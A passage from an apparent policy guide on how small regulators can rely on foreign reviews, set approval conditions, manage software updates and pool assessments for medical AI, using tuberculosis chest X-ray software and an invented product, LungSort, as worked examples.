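Some of these differences affect the software's accuracy, while others affect what happens after it produces a score. If there is no signal, the score arrives the next day, after the person with tuberculosis has gone home. The company offers a version that runs on a laptop without a connection. This is another difference from the assessed product, so the officers ask for proof that the laptop gives the same scores as the server.

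### Choosing between recognition, abridged review and full review

IMDRF leaves each regulator to decide how far to rely on a foreign decision. The choice follows from what the earlier steps turned up.

| Choice | When it suits an AI product |
|---|---|
| Recognition | An authority with AI experience did the original review, and the version, use and threshold match. Local patients, equipment and staff resemble those in the report. |
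| Abridged review | The regulator has the report, and only some of its findings fail to carry over. |
| Full review | The regulator has no report, no outside body examined the product, or the ministry plans a use that the reviewers never considered. |

Recognition will seldom suit X-ray software in a poor country, because the conditions in the top row are hard to meet. Most small regulators cannot do a full review, so a product that needs one should wait until the company provides better evidence or another trusted body has reviewed it.

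The law may limit the choice. If it requires the regulator to make the final decision itself, IMDRF suggests relying heavily on the foreign review and then issuing a separate national decision. In another IMDRF example, a regulator could legally accept foreign audits of factories but not foreign reviews of products, so it accepted the audits immediately, shortened its own product reviews and worked on changing the law. Audits are an easy place to start because the Medical Device Single Audit Program already lets one audit of a manufacturer serve several countries. IMDRF also prefers basing reliance on device law rather than on provisions borrowed from medicines law.

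Agencies that now rely confidently on other regulators began cautiously. According to APACMed, Thailand's regulator piloted reliance on a small number of products before extending it to whole classes of device. Singapore's regulator kept reviewing selected parts of each file itself, so that its staff learned from the foreign assessments. This partly answers the fear that reliance erodes skill, but the evidence is the two regulators' own account of their success, given at a workshop they both helped convene.

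LungSort gets an abridged review. The officers accept the European findings on software engineering, security and the company's quality system. They examine four things themselves: the lower threshold, the portable machine, patients with HIV, and use without a radiologist. For each, they record what the company has shown and what only a local test can show.

### Setting conditions

A regulator can attach conditions when it approves a product, and this is often the best use of what it learned in its review. According to APACMed, Australia's regulator has accepted an overseas certificate while narrowing the intended use and requiring the company to collect long-term data. A small agency can do the same by turning the gaps it found into conditions of approval. The officers set five conditions for LungSort.

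1. Staff may use it only for people aged 18 and over, as the European reviewers assumed.
2. The clinical officer may send anyone with symptoms for a sputum test, whatever the score.
3. The approval names version 5.1, and a local test must support the threshold before the vans start work.
4. The company has ten days to report any recall, refusal or withdrawal in another country.
5. The approval lapses after 18 months unless the company supplies results from at least 200 tuberculosis patients with HIV.

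The fourth condition is that the regulator decides in advance how to treat a withdrawal abroad. IMDRF leaves this to each regulator and notes that the reason may matter. Leaving a market because of poor sales is not evidence that the software is dangerous. If the company leaves after missed diagnoses, the regulator should suspend the product at home while it investigates.

The playbook also suggests deciding whether to publish that an approval is based on reliance. If the conditions are published too, a hospital buyer can see that the country approved LungSort for adults only.

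### Planning for updates

AI companies want to retrain their software often, and a new regulatory application for each version would be slow. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the product. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new training data, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without another application, as long as the intended use stays within what the FDA authorised. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the maker specifies at the first assessment.

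These plans benefit patients because a company that finds its system performs poorly on images from one X-ray machine can fix it within weeks. They are also stricter than letting the company decide which updates are minor. However, the foreign authority agreed to tests suited to its own patients, which is a problem for a country relying on its approval.

Suppose a plan allows a new version if its sensitivity does not fall on a fixed set of X-rays that includes 500 from people with tuberculosis, 20 of whom also have HIV. The old version flags 445 of the 500, or 89 percent. The new one flags 455, or 91 percent, so the company releases it, as the plan allows. But among the 20 people with HIV, the number flagged drops from 15 to 12. If those rates held in a country where a third of tuberculosis patients have HIV, sensitivity there would fall from about 85 to 82 percent. Twenty patients are too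 few to show whether the decline is real, so even a careful reader of the results might dismiss it.

Versions can also diverge when a small country's regulator demands a full application for every change. The company may keep selling the old version there, faults included, while richer customers get the corrected one. APACMed's workshop paper describes the two versions as "apple and apple" at registration and "apple and banana" by the end. The association wants regulators to rely on each other's reviews of changes as well as of new products, which would save companies money and get corrections to patients sooner. This works only if another regulator reviewed the change, and under a predetermined plan the authority reviewed only the plan.

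A regulator can avoid both problems by asking for the change plan during its first review and sorting future updates in advance.

| Type of update | What the regulator asks for |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves every score unchanged | Notice, and proof that old and new versions give the same scores on a fixed set of images |
| Retraining under a plan that a foreign authority has authorised | The test results before release, with separate figures for patients like the country's own |
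| New threshold, new group of patients or new disease | A fresh application |

Seven months after the vans start work, the company announces version 5.2, retrained on images from newer machines. Its notified body had agreed beforehand that this kind of retraining would need no new review. The officers ask how version 5.2 performs in people with HIV. The company has no figures, so the officers keep the vans on version 5.1. The company replies that it will stop supporting 5.1 in a year, so the officers have until then to get the new version tested on their own patients or find another product.

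## Independent testing done once for many countries: tuberculosis X-ray software

A small country does not always have to do its own testing to learn how a product performs in people with HIV. For tuberculosis X-ray software, WHO has twice evaluated commercial products on images that the testers kept from the vendors, and any ministry can use the results. The results are a good guide to which products are accurate, but a much weaker guide to how a product will perform in a particular clinic or whether it is worth the money.

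### The 2021 recommendation

The panel behind WHO's 2021 guideline accepted only evaluations that used a standard collection of X-rays, which included each person's diagnosis, and kept that collection from software developers. Three evaluations qualified, and each covered CAD4TB from Delft Imaging, qXR from Qure.ai and INSIGHT CXR from Lunit, the only such products with a CE mark by January 2020. Panel members saw the results without the brand names, according to WHO.

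The panel looked separately at two uses. Screening means looking for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care, typically fewer than 5 percent of whom have it. Triage means sorting patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, about 10 to 20 percent of whom have it. Suppose software with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity examines 1,000 people in a village where 20 have tuberculosis. It flags 18 people with the disease and 294 without it. In a clinic where 150 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 135 with it and 255 without it. The laboratory has a similar number of people to test in both places, but finds more than seven times as many cases in the clinic.

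The evaluations used methods too different for the panel to combine their results, so it compared the ranges of results. The software's range overlapped heavily with that of human readers, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between them. It thought the comparison might understate how well the software performs relative to human readers, because the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics may be less skilled than the readers in the studies. However, the panel had no evidence that the software could detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis, which a human reader might notice.

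WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation covers ordinary frontal digital X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The panel did not know whether the software worked on older film images. A later brand would also qualify if outside testing showed that it was no worse than the original three.

### How a hidden test set works

FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests for poorer countries, built a platform for testing tuberculosis X-ray software independently. Arentz and Ruhwald (2024), who both work at FIND, report in *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* that it holds almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions. Developers do not receive the images and have no access to the platform during an evaluation.

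A vendor that runs its own study can pick the hospitals, try several thresholds once it knows who was ill, and leave a disappointing result unpublished. On the platform, the software has to score images the vendor did not choose, from people whose diagnoses the vendor does not know. Every product is tested on the same images, so a ministry can compare products directly. It could not do that with the vendors' brochures, since one company may have tested on hospital patients with advanced disease and another on healthy-looking villagers.

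The test images have to stay secret, because a vendor that trained its next version on them would get an excellent score that didn't show how well the software reads new X-rays. *Diagnostic accuracy of chest X-ray interpretation for tuberculosis* (2022), a meta-analysis of three products, pooled the individual records of 2,756 people from six screening studies. According to its data statement, FIND cannot give the images to AI developers because it wants to reuse them to assess new versions. As a result, outside researchers cannot easily rerun FIND's analysis.

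The vendor still has some influence because it decides which version to submit. If it could submit version after version, it might eventually get a good score partly by luck, so FIND would have to limit the attempts or keep adding new images. FIND also takes its images from published studies, so the research groups that collected them may have copies, and a company that has worked with one of those groups could already have trained on some of them.

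The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, also holds a collection of 30,957 X-rays from four screening projects between 2015 and 2020, and invites companies to have their products evaluated on it. A product that does well on both this collection and FIND's is a safer choice than one that does well on only one.

### The six products WHO approved in 2025

In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND tested the submissions. A WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025, and in June WHO announced that six products met its performance standards, as EATG reported. *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) lists the six as the original three plus DrAid from VinBrain, Genki from DeepTek and InferRead DR Chest from InferVision.

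WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes FIND's full report, with separate chapters on screening in the community and in health facilities. A ministry that plans to send out mobile vans should read the community chapter, since a product can do well in one setting and only adequately in the other. The statement also lists a FIND employee as a member of the advisory group. This is a small conflict of interest because FIND does not sell the software, but it would be better if nobody from the organisation that ran the test helped judge the results.

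### How the products compare

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) is another comparison, in addition to FIND's. It used images from 1,032 people screened by a mobile X-ray programme in Viet Nam. A laboratory test of sputum had found tuberculosis in 133 of them. Two clinicians, an expert and a less experienced reader, read every image without knowing the test results. The expert flagged 127 of the 133 and cleared 42 percent of the people without tuberculosis. The less experienced reader flagged 109 and cleared 57 percent.

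The researchers then set each product's threshold so that it caught as many cases as one of the readers, and counted how many people without tuberculosis it cleared. The table shows the products WHO now recommends.

| Product | WHO recommendation | Version in the 2021 comparison | Cleared when matched to the expert (expert: 42%) | Cleared when matched to the less experienced reader (reader: 57%) |
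|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR | 2021 | 3 | 49% | 66% |
| CAD4TB | 2021 | 7 | 45% | 66% |
| INSIGHT CXR | 2021 | 3.1 | 39% | 65% |
| Genki | 2025 | 2 | 46% | 63% |
| InferRead DR Chest | 2025 | 1 | 26% | 57% |
| DrAid | 2025 | Not included | – | – |

Six of the 12 products did about as well as the expert, and the top three in the table clearly beat the less experienced reader. InferRead did significantly worse than the expert in 2021, and WHO approved it four years later. A ministry without access to such a comparison could have bought the weakest product, an early version from Dr CADx, which was no better than chance at telling ill people from healthy ones.

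The researchers ran only three of the products themselves. The other nine companies ran their own software and sent back the scores, so the test depended partly on their honesty. A company could have had a radiologist correct the scores, or used a version it did not sell. Nothing suggests that any of them did, but a platform such as FIND's prevents this.

Six of the seven best products did significantly worse in people who had had tuberculosis before, probably because old scars look like new disease. The measure was the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For qXR it was 0.86 in people with no history of tuberculosis and 0.73 in those with one. Genki's figure also differed between the two X-ray machines, at 0.81 on one and 0.72 on the other, although the people screened on each machine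 differed too.

Chest X-rays have low specificity where HIV and previous tuberculosis are common (Scott, 2025), which makes South Africa a harder setting for them. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products there on 774 people, 258 of whom had the disease. INSIGHT CXR came close to 0.9 on the same measure, qXR and InferRead fell between 0.8 and 0.9, and three products were below 0.8. The best threshold also differed between products and between versions of the same product, so a clinic that changes supplier or installs an update cannot assume its old threshold still works.

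The most useful comparison for a ministry choosing among the six approved products is *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026). It tested all six, plus one called Radify, on 3,901 adults who had gone to clinics in seven countries after coughing for at least two weeks. At 90 percent sensitivity, specificity ranged from 31 to 73.5 percent. Only CAD4TB (73.5 percent), qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached the usual minimum of 70 percent. The three products that WHO added in 2025 fell below it.

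Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people with a cough, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. At 90 percent sensitivity, the best and worst of the seven products would each find 90 of the 100. The best would send about 330 people for a sputum test and the worst about 710. A laboratory that can do 400 tests could handle the referrals from the best product but not the worst.

WHO may still have been right to approve the newer products, because these findings come from different patients than FIND's test and possibly different software versions. But WHO's approval is a minimum standard. If a ministry treats the six products as interchangeable and buys the cheapest, the extra laboratory supplies it needs could cost many times what it saved.

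### What a shared test cannot show about a clinic

Genki's results show how much accuracy depends on who is tested. In the seven-country comparison, it correctly ruled out tuberculosis in fewer than 70 percent of people without the disease. In a 2026 test on 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City, Codlin and colleagues found that it did so in 89 percent, while detecting 91 percent of people who had the disease.

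Part of the gap comes from the people tested, and part may come from how the Vietnamese researchers decided who was ill. They counted anyone whose X-ray looked normal to both a radiologist and qXR as healthy, without a sputum test. If Genki also missed a case that both had missed, it was marked correct. Only 58 people in the test had tuberculosis, so Genki's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 97 percent. DeepTek, Genki's maker, ran the software.

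Some differences between countries shrink if each place sets its own threshold. Worodria and colleagues found that this helped for most groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis. Those groups make up a large share of patients in much of southern Africa.

A shared test also cannot show how many positive X-ray results a clinic's laboratory can follow up. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project in a poor district of Manila that started CAD4TB at a threshold of 25, to match the share of people its radiologists had been referring. Staff raised it to 28 after two weeks, when referrals went above that share, and later to 32. At 28, about 33 of every 100 people screened went for a sputum test and 4.9 were found to have tuberculosis. At 32, fewer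 than 25 went for a test and 4.2 were found to have the disease. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 seems to have led to seven fewer cases found and at least 75 fewer tests per 1,000 people screened, though the people who came may also have changed.

Shared tests also have to be repeated when vendors update their software. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) was the first independent comparison of successive versions of INSIGHT CXR, which WHO had recommended since 2021. FIND's platform could make such comparisons routine, because running another version on images it already holds should cost far less than a new study. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) reports that WHO also advises programmes to run a short local study before choosing a threshold.

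### Prequalification for the same software

WHO's 2025 approval is easy to confuse with prequalification, and a vendor could call either one "WHO approval". They are separate processes.

| | 2025 approval | Prequalification |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | WHO's tuberculosis programme | WHO's prequalification unit |
| Main evidence | FIND's test on hidden images | The maker's file on engineering, quality control, past faults and clinical studies |
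| Checks afterwards | New versions need new tests | Audits, and removal from the list if the maker breaks the rules |
| Evidence that patients benefit | Not required | Not required |
| Products by late 2026 | Six | Apparently none |

WHO (2024) limited its draft prequalification specification to software that replaces a human reader, so a product sold to assist a radiologist does not qualify. This suits countries with few radiologists, but the software replaces only the radiologist's decision about the image. WHO still expects a trained radiographer to operate the machine, judge whether the picture is good enough and notice things such as an implanted device. A mobile X-ray van staffed only by a clinical officer would not meet that expectation.

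The draft also limits the software to digital images. Many clinics still have X-ray machines that produce film, and Genki can read a phone photograph of the film. In the 2026 Vietnamese test, using phone photographs lowered the share of healthy people Genki cleared from 89 to 81 percent, which may be acceptable for a clinic with no digital equipment. A ministry that buys the software for this purpose should know that the draft does not cover it.

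WHO published the final specification in 2025 and has since opened the programme to tuberculosis screening technologies, but it does not appear to have prequalified any X-ray software by late 2026. If a vendor claims its software is prequalified, an official can check WHO's public list.

### The case against prequalifying it, and the case for

Mateen and colleagues doubt that prequalification suits this software. They argue mainly that a single set of clinical studies cannot guarantee an AI model's performance elsewhere. They also deny that meeting the specification's evidence requirements is even a useful first test.

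The first claim is right, and Genki's results support it. The second is too strong, because both the 12-product and the seven-country comparisons separated strong products from weak ones, and a product that does no better than chance in Viet Nam is unlikely to be worth trying in Malawi. A single good test is much more reliable for ruling out bad products than for predicting how well a good one will perform elsewhere.

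They also fear that a fixed WHO listing could discourage national regulators from adopting predetermined change control plans. WHO could address this by listing the plan along with the product and requiring each new version to pass a test on FIND's images. For generative AI, they suggest that WHO issue a digital certificate tied to one specific version, which any country could look up. The same idea would work for X-ray software.

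The hardest question Mateen and colleagues raise is what prequalification adds when many of these products already have approval from strict regulators and are in wide use. One answer is that those approvals may cover a different use, such as helping a radiologist in a well-equipped hospital, while the specification requires the use that poorer countries need. FIND's test also examines only accuracy, so a product could pass it and still have poor security or a maker that ignores reports of faults, and few regulators in poorer countries can check these things. Mateen and colleagues accept part of this, since under the more modest of their two proposals WHO would keep checking makers against international standards to take work off national regulators.

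They would prefer WHO to leave ordinary AI devices to regional centres, such as the African Medicines Agency, and concentrate on the newest technology. Darko heads that agency, which would benefit if donors followed the advice. Still, regional reviewers could examine local evidence that WHO would never see. But building up the centres will take years, and countries will be buying software in the meantime.

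### Whether the software is worth the money

Mateen and colleagues also find it odd that WHO chose this software as the first AI product to prequalify, because they see substantial evidence that it is poor value. Their evidence is two papers from one trial in Malawi, the main report and an analysis of what the patients spent.

In the PROSPECT trial, published in 2021, MacPherson and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,460 adults with a cough at a clinic in Blantyre to three groups. The first had usual care, and the second had usual care and an HIV test. The third had an HIV test and a chest X-ray read by an older version of CAD4TB, followed by a sputum test for anyone with a high score. Within eight weeks, five people in the first group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with eight in the second and 15 in the third. The median wait for treatment was 11 days in the usual-care group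 and one day in the X-ray group.

The X-rays seem to have found more people with tuberculosis and got them treated sooner, though the numbers are small. The third group cost about $20 more per person than usual care. If Malawi were willing to pay $1,200 for an extra year of healthy life, the estimated chance that this was good value was zero, compared with about 84 percent for HIV testing alone.

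The trial is strong evidence about that clinic in that year. Fewer patients had tuberculosis than the researchers expected, which raised the cost of finding each case. Eight weeks was also too short to count the infections that early treatment prevents. The review of AI for tuberculosis concludes that the software may be cost-effective, or save money, where many people are screened and many of those with tuberculosis have no symptoms.

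In July 2026, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) announced that it and Unitaid, a global health funder, had agreed lower prices with the makers of CAD4TB and Genki. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can pay $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray machine for unlimited use, down from the usual $7,000 to $12,000. Many programmes had been unable to afford renewals after donor funding fell and their original licences ran out.

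At the new price, the software costs about $2.50 a person on a machine that screens 1,000 people a year and about 25 cents on one that screens 10,000. The X-ray machine, staff and sputum tests now account for most of the expense, so a product with a lower licence fee but more false alarms can easily cost more overall. The fee also includes updates, and a ministry that accepts them automatically may soon be using a version that FIND has never tested.

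Each country has to work out the software's value for itself, because it depends on local prices and on how common tuberculosis is. Malaysia's health ministry did so in *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, where it considered whether the country should use the software at all and did its own cost-effectiveness analysis. A ministry without economists could start with the Manila project's figures for the number of sputum tests needed per case found, then replace them with its own after the first few months.

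## Regional and international pooling among regulators

A shared test like FIND's measures how accurately a product reads X-rays, but a regulator still has to examine the maker's engineering file, decide whether to allow the product, and find out when it fails. A regulator with four device officers can do little of this alone. Medicines regulators in Africa and the Caribbean have shared such work with their neighbours for years, and their results suggest what countries could expect from sharing reviews of AI.

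### What regulators can pool

Regulators can pool experts, assessments, decisions, safety reports and purchasing. Each is roughly harder to share than the one before.

To share experts, an agency has to spare little more than one member of staff for a week or two. The East African Community, a regional bloc, started its programme by sending regulators' staff to Copenhagen to join WHO's prequalification assessments, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*. It later stopped because the arrangement was unsustainable, and now holds its own sessions in the region.

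To share assessments, countries have to ask companies for the same file, and companies have to let all the countries see it. The agencies also have to trust each other's reports even when their staffing is unequal. In East Africa, Burundi's regulator had three reviewers and Tanzania's had 55.

A shared decision usually requires a change in the law. A government may then have to allow a product that its own officials would have refused, and its regulator may lose the review fee.

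Pooling safety reports is harder still because the work is continuous. A country can adopt its neighbours' decision quickly, but it can contribute safety reports only if nurses send them and an official investigates them. Reports about AI also have to give the software version, the threshold and the X-ray machine used, or other countries cannot tell whether they have the same fault.

Joint purchasing also involves money, so countries have to want the same product in the same budget year and trust each other to pay. Sharing decisions before buying jointly is a sensible order for a group of regulators starting out, but it is not strict, since UN agencies already buy medicines for many countries that have never shared a decision.

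### Joint reviews in East Africa

Seven East African regulators have reviewed medicines together since July 2015. A company sends its file to Tanzania's regulator, which checks that it is complete. Two authorities review the file in turn, and representatives of all seven then meet to agree on questions for the company. After up to three rounds of questions, the East African Community's secretariat issues a recommendation. The company must still apply to each country separately and pay each country's fee. Uganda's regulator leads the factory inspections.

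The group reviewed some 202 products in about ten years and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 documents on similar schemes, reports that the median time for a joint review in East Africa fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while applications rose from nine to 44 a year.

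Progress between those years was much less steady. *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023) covers the 69 products that the group recommended between 2018 and 2021. The median approval time was 933 days in 2018, 311 in 2019, 274 in 2020 and 606 in 2021. With so few products a year, a few slow applications can change the median a lot, so a ministry should not treat 259 days as a dependable figure.

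Regulators took longer over their share of the assessment than companies did, with a median of 327 days against 176 in 2018 and 316 against 90 in 2021. Mashingia and colleagues mainly blame the delays on companies that were slow to answer questions, but their own figures only partly support this. The regulators were short of reviewers, and Tanzania's staff had other priorities.

Whether the joint route saves time depends on the country. In 2023, a full national review of a generic medicine took an average of 85 days in Tanzania, 284 in Uganda and 735 in Rwanda, according to *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines*. A company that wants to sell only in Tanzania has little reason to use the joint review, but one that wants to sell in Rwanda could save more than a year if Rwanda acted promptly on the recommendation.

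### ZaZiBoNa in southern Africa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded ZaZiBoNa in 2013 to review medicines jointly. One country writes the first review of a medicine, another country writes a second, and WHO checks the quality of both. Assessors from all the participating countries then discuss the medicine at a quarterly meeting, which the members take turns hosting and paying for.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the group had considered 289 products by October 2019, 95 percent of them generics. Of the 203 completed reviews, 56 percent ended in a positive recommendation and 20 percent in a negative one. Companies withdrew the other 24 percent. A small regulator may find it hard to refuse a product on its own, so it is encouraging that the group was willing to recommend against so many.

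The median time to a recommendation was five months in 2014, nine months in each of the next three years, 18 months in 2018, and nine months again in 2019. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* gives a median of 12 months for the 333 applications assessed by December 2021. The yearly figures exclude the time a file spent in national review before the group considered it and the time countries took to act on the recommendation.

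ZaZiBoNa's joint recommendations are cheap. Niyibizi and colleagues report that each costs $2,768, not much more than the $2,000 that Uganda or Tanzania charges a company per application.

### The Caribbean Regulatory System

Some groups of states are too small to run a scheme like ZaZiBoNa. The Caribbean Regulatory System, based in Trinidad and Tobago, serves 15 member states with about 17 million people in total. It considers only medicines that WHO or another reference authority has already accepted. Its staff confirm that the product is the same one that was accepted, check selected parts of the file, and recommend it to the member states.

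*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system took a median of 57.5 days to approve ten products in 2017 and 148 days to approve 11 in 2018. Its only full-time technical officer post was vacant from December 2017 until March 2018. Applications also became harder to assess, because fewer came through WHO's prequalification programme. Even the 2018 median compares well with the African schemes, but the Caribbean system confirms another authority's review, which is much less work than doing a new one.

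Much of the evidence about these schemes comes from people who run them. Mashingia works for the East African Community's secretariat, Sithole for the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates ZaZiBoNa, and Extavour for the Caribbean system. All three report delays openly, but none of their studies had a comparison group, so they cannot show how the same products would have fared without pooling.

### The wait after a joint recommendation

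All three schemes only recommend products. Each country still has to register a product before a company can sell it there, and this step is often slower than the joint review.

| Scheme | Products | Median time to a joint recommendation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African Community | About 202 reviewed and 107 recommended in ten years | 259 days in 2023 | National registration took a median of seven months, against a target of three |
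| ZaZiBoNa | 333 assessed by December 2021 | 12 months | Countries registered 152 of 235 products |
| Caribbean Regulatory System | More than 100 recommended since April 2017 | 148 days in 2018 | Few governments had bought the products |

Seven months is an improvement on earlier years, if the two studies measured the same thing. For products recommended between 2018 and 2021, Mashingia and colleagues found that the median wait for national authorisation ranged from 515 days in Tanzania to 965 in Burundi, against a target of 116. National committees insisted on considering each product again, and companies were slow to pay the fees. Many companies did not apply in every member country, and Tanzania granted more authorisations than any other member.

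In the Caribbean, member states are supposed to decide within 60 days, but Liberti and colleagues had no data on whether they did. *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM* found that few governments bought the recommended products. A regional approval is of little use to patients if ministries ignore it when they order medicines.

Under ZaZiBoNa, a company applies and pays in each country before the joint review begins. But the group has no legal standing of its own, so each country still sends the company questions separately and at different times. According to *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices*, this disrupts the shared timetable and delays registration.

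The wait would be worse for software. A joint review of 259 days followed by seven months of national procedure takes more than 15 months. By then LungSort, the invented X-ray product, would probably have reached a new version, and the countries would be registering one that the company was about to stop supporting. A scheme for AI would therefore have to review the company's plan for updates along with the product. National officers could also check the product against local patients, equipment and staffing during the joint review, leaving only the formal decision for the end. Mashingia and colleagues suggest collecting all fees centrally and fast-tracking products that have a joint recommendation, which would also help with software.

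### The African Medicines Agency

In February 2019, the African Union adopted a treaty to create the African Medicines Agency, and the treaty came into force in November 2021. The agency, based in Kigali, has been operating since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By late October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 member states had ratified the treaty (allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026)). South Africa and Nigeria, which have two of Africa's stronger medicines regulators, were not among the 31 that had ratified by December 2025. Countries outside the treaty can still take part in some of the technical work.

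The African Medicines Agency cannot approve a product for the whole continent. It coordinates scientific reviews and lists products that pass, and each country then decides for itself (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026, *The African Medicines Agency*; Darko is the agency's director general). In a pilot that began in 2023, before the agency was operating, 18 manufacturers proposed 64 products and the organisers shortlisted 24, all of them medicines. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, published in August 2026, still describes joint reviews, shared inspections and market surveillance as being in early or pilot stages.

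On 26 October 2026 the agency swore in seven technical committees. One covers medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). The reports of the launch do not mention AI, but tuberculosis X-ray software should fall within this committee's remit as a medical device. The committee is a welcome addition, because the list of technical committees that Ismail and colleagues published in February did not include devices. Scheduling software or a formula that sets insurance contributions would probably still fall outside the agency's work.

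allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026) reports that the agency opened two hubs a day later. One coordinates training and placements for regulators' staff. The other advises manufacturers early in a product's development, mainly to encourage production in Africa. The training hub is more useful to a ministry buying foreign AI, provided it teaches regulators to review software. Officials could ask for that now, while the agency is still deciding which skills to teach first.

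### HealthAI's network

HealthAI, a small non-profit in Geneva, runs the Global Regulatory Network, which is specifically for AI in health. Its ten members are the United Kingdom, Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines and Portugal, which joined in July 2026. According to HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025*, Rwanda also finalised an agreement in late 2025, but it is not on the later list of members.

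A government that wants to join first goes through a review of its readiness and commitment. It then signs an agreement that covers data sharing, and HealthAI assesses its regulatory system and trains its staff. Members can list AI products in a public directory and report harm through an early warning system. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, said when it joined that members would share safety warnings, monitor how AI tools perform in practice and shape international standards together.

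HealthAI's published accounts describe much more activity in recruitment and training than in handling cases.

| | Announced | Done so far, by HealthAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Ten "pioneer" countries | Ten members by July 2026 |
| Training | Workshops and advice for each member | First workshop for a member, in Zambia in November 2025, with 15 participants |
| Directory | A public list of AI products registered in member countries | No figure for the number of products listed |
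| Early warning system | Prompt reports of harm and a coordinated response | No account of an alert or of any action taken |

The directory also serves as promotion, since HealthAI invites members to "showcase" locally validated products. A listing is therefore a reason to ask the country that listed the product for its test results, but it does not replace them.

The early warning system could be more useful, because no small country will see enough faults by itself to spot every pattern, but much depends on who receives the alerts. Regulators signed for Britain and Portugal, but the Indian signatories were a research institute and the government's AI programme, and Vietnam's was the health ministry's information centre. If alerts will go to an office that cannot order clinics to stop using a product, the government should arrange before signing for someone there to pass them quickly to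 an agency that can.

HealthAI had 18 staff in 2025. Its funders include the British, Norwegian and Singaporean governments, a Canadian public research funder, and foundations. It also takes money from the drug maker Merck KGaA, the health company Johnson & Johnson, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Funders sit on a council that contributes to strategic decisions. The council's chair, who heads Singapore's regulator and signed Singapore's membership agreement, attends HealthAI's board without a vote. A ministry should ask whether these companies can see safety reports before regulators act on them, though none of this shows that they influence the network's work.

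### Three ways to divide the work

Countries that want to review AI together have three main designs to choose from.

| | One agency decides for all | Joint review, national decisions | A lead country reviews for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The European Union's central approval of certain medicines, which binds all 27 members | ZaZiBoNa and the African Medicines Agency | Parts of the East African scheme, such as Uganda's lead on inspections |
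| Cost | High to set up, low for each product | Low to set up, but every product needs meetings | Lowest overall, but it falls mostly on the lead country |
| Speed | One wait | Two waits, and the second can be longer | Depends on the lead country's backlog, then on each national decision |
| Accountability | The agency answers to all the governments together | Each regulator answers for its own decision, but can blame the joint report | Each regulator answers for its decision, but the lead has no duty to foreign patients |
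| Fit with small states | Good if they accept the agency's authority | Staff learn a lot, but a tiny agency struggles to contribute | Little work for them, and little learning |

Pooling saves the most work on the technical review. If a thorough review of X-ray software takes one person 60 working days, ten regulators working separately would spend 600 days on the same file. If one regulator does the review, a second spends 20 days checking it, and the other eight each spend three days reading and discussing it, the total is 104 days.

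A single agency with binding powers would avoid the second wait, but it takes years to build and requires governments to give up decisions they have so far kept. Even without such powers, the African Medicines Agency budgeted $7.57 million for staff for eight months of 2025 and planned a core team of 43.

For the next few years, most small countries would do best if one country led AI reviews for the group, a second checked its work, and each country then made its own decision by a deadline. Few regulators have anyone who can review such software, and regulators without that skill cannot produce a good review just by working together. But the lead country may favour a company based on its own territory, and if one specialist leaves, reviews may stop for the whole group, much as the vacant post slowed the Caribbean system. The second reviewer reduces both risks. Smaller members could also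 send an officer to work on each review, so that the lead role can eventually rotate.

Pooling can also fill gaps in the evidence. LungSort's European file had so few tuberculosis patients with HIV that the plausible range for its sensitivity in that group was 25 percentage points wide. If five countries each contributed results from 40 such patients and the software flagged 158 of the 200, the range would narrow to about 11 points, from 73 to 84 percent. Each country would still have to report its own figures, in case the software did much worse in one country than in the others.

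### The sovereignty objection

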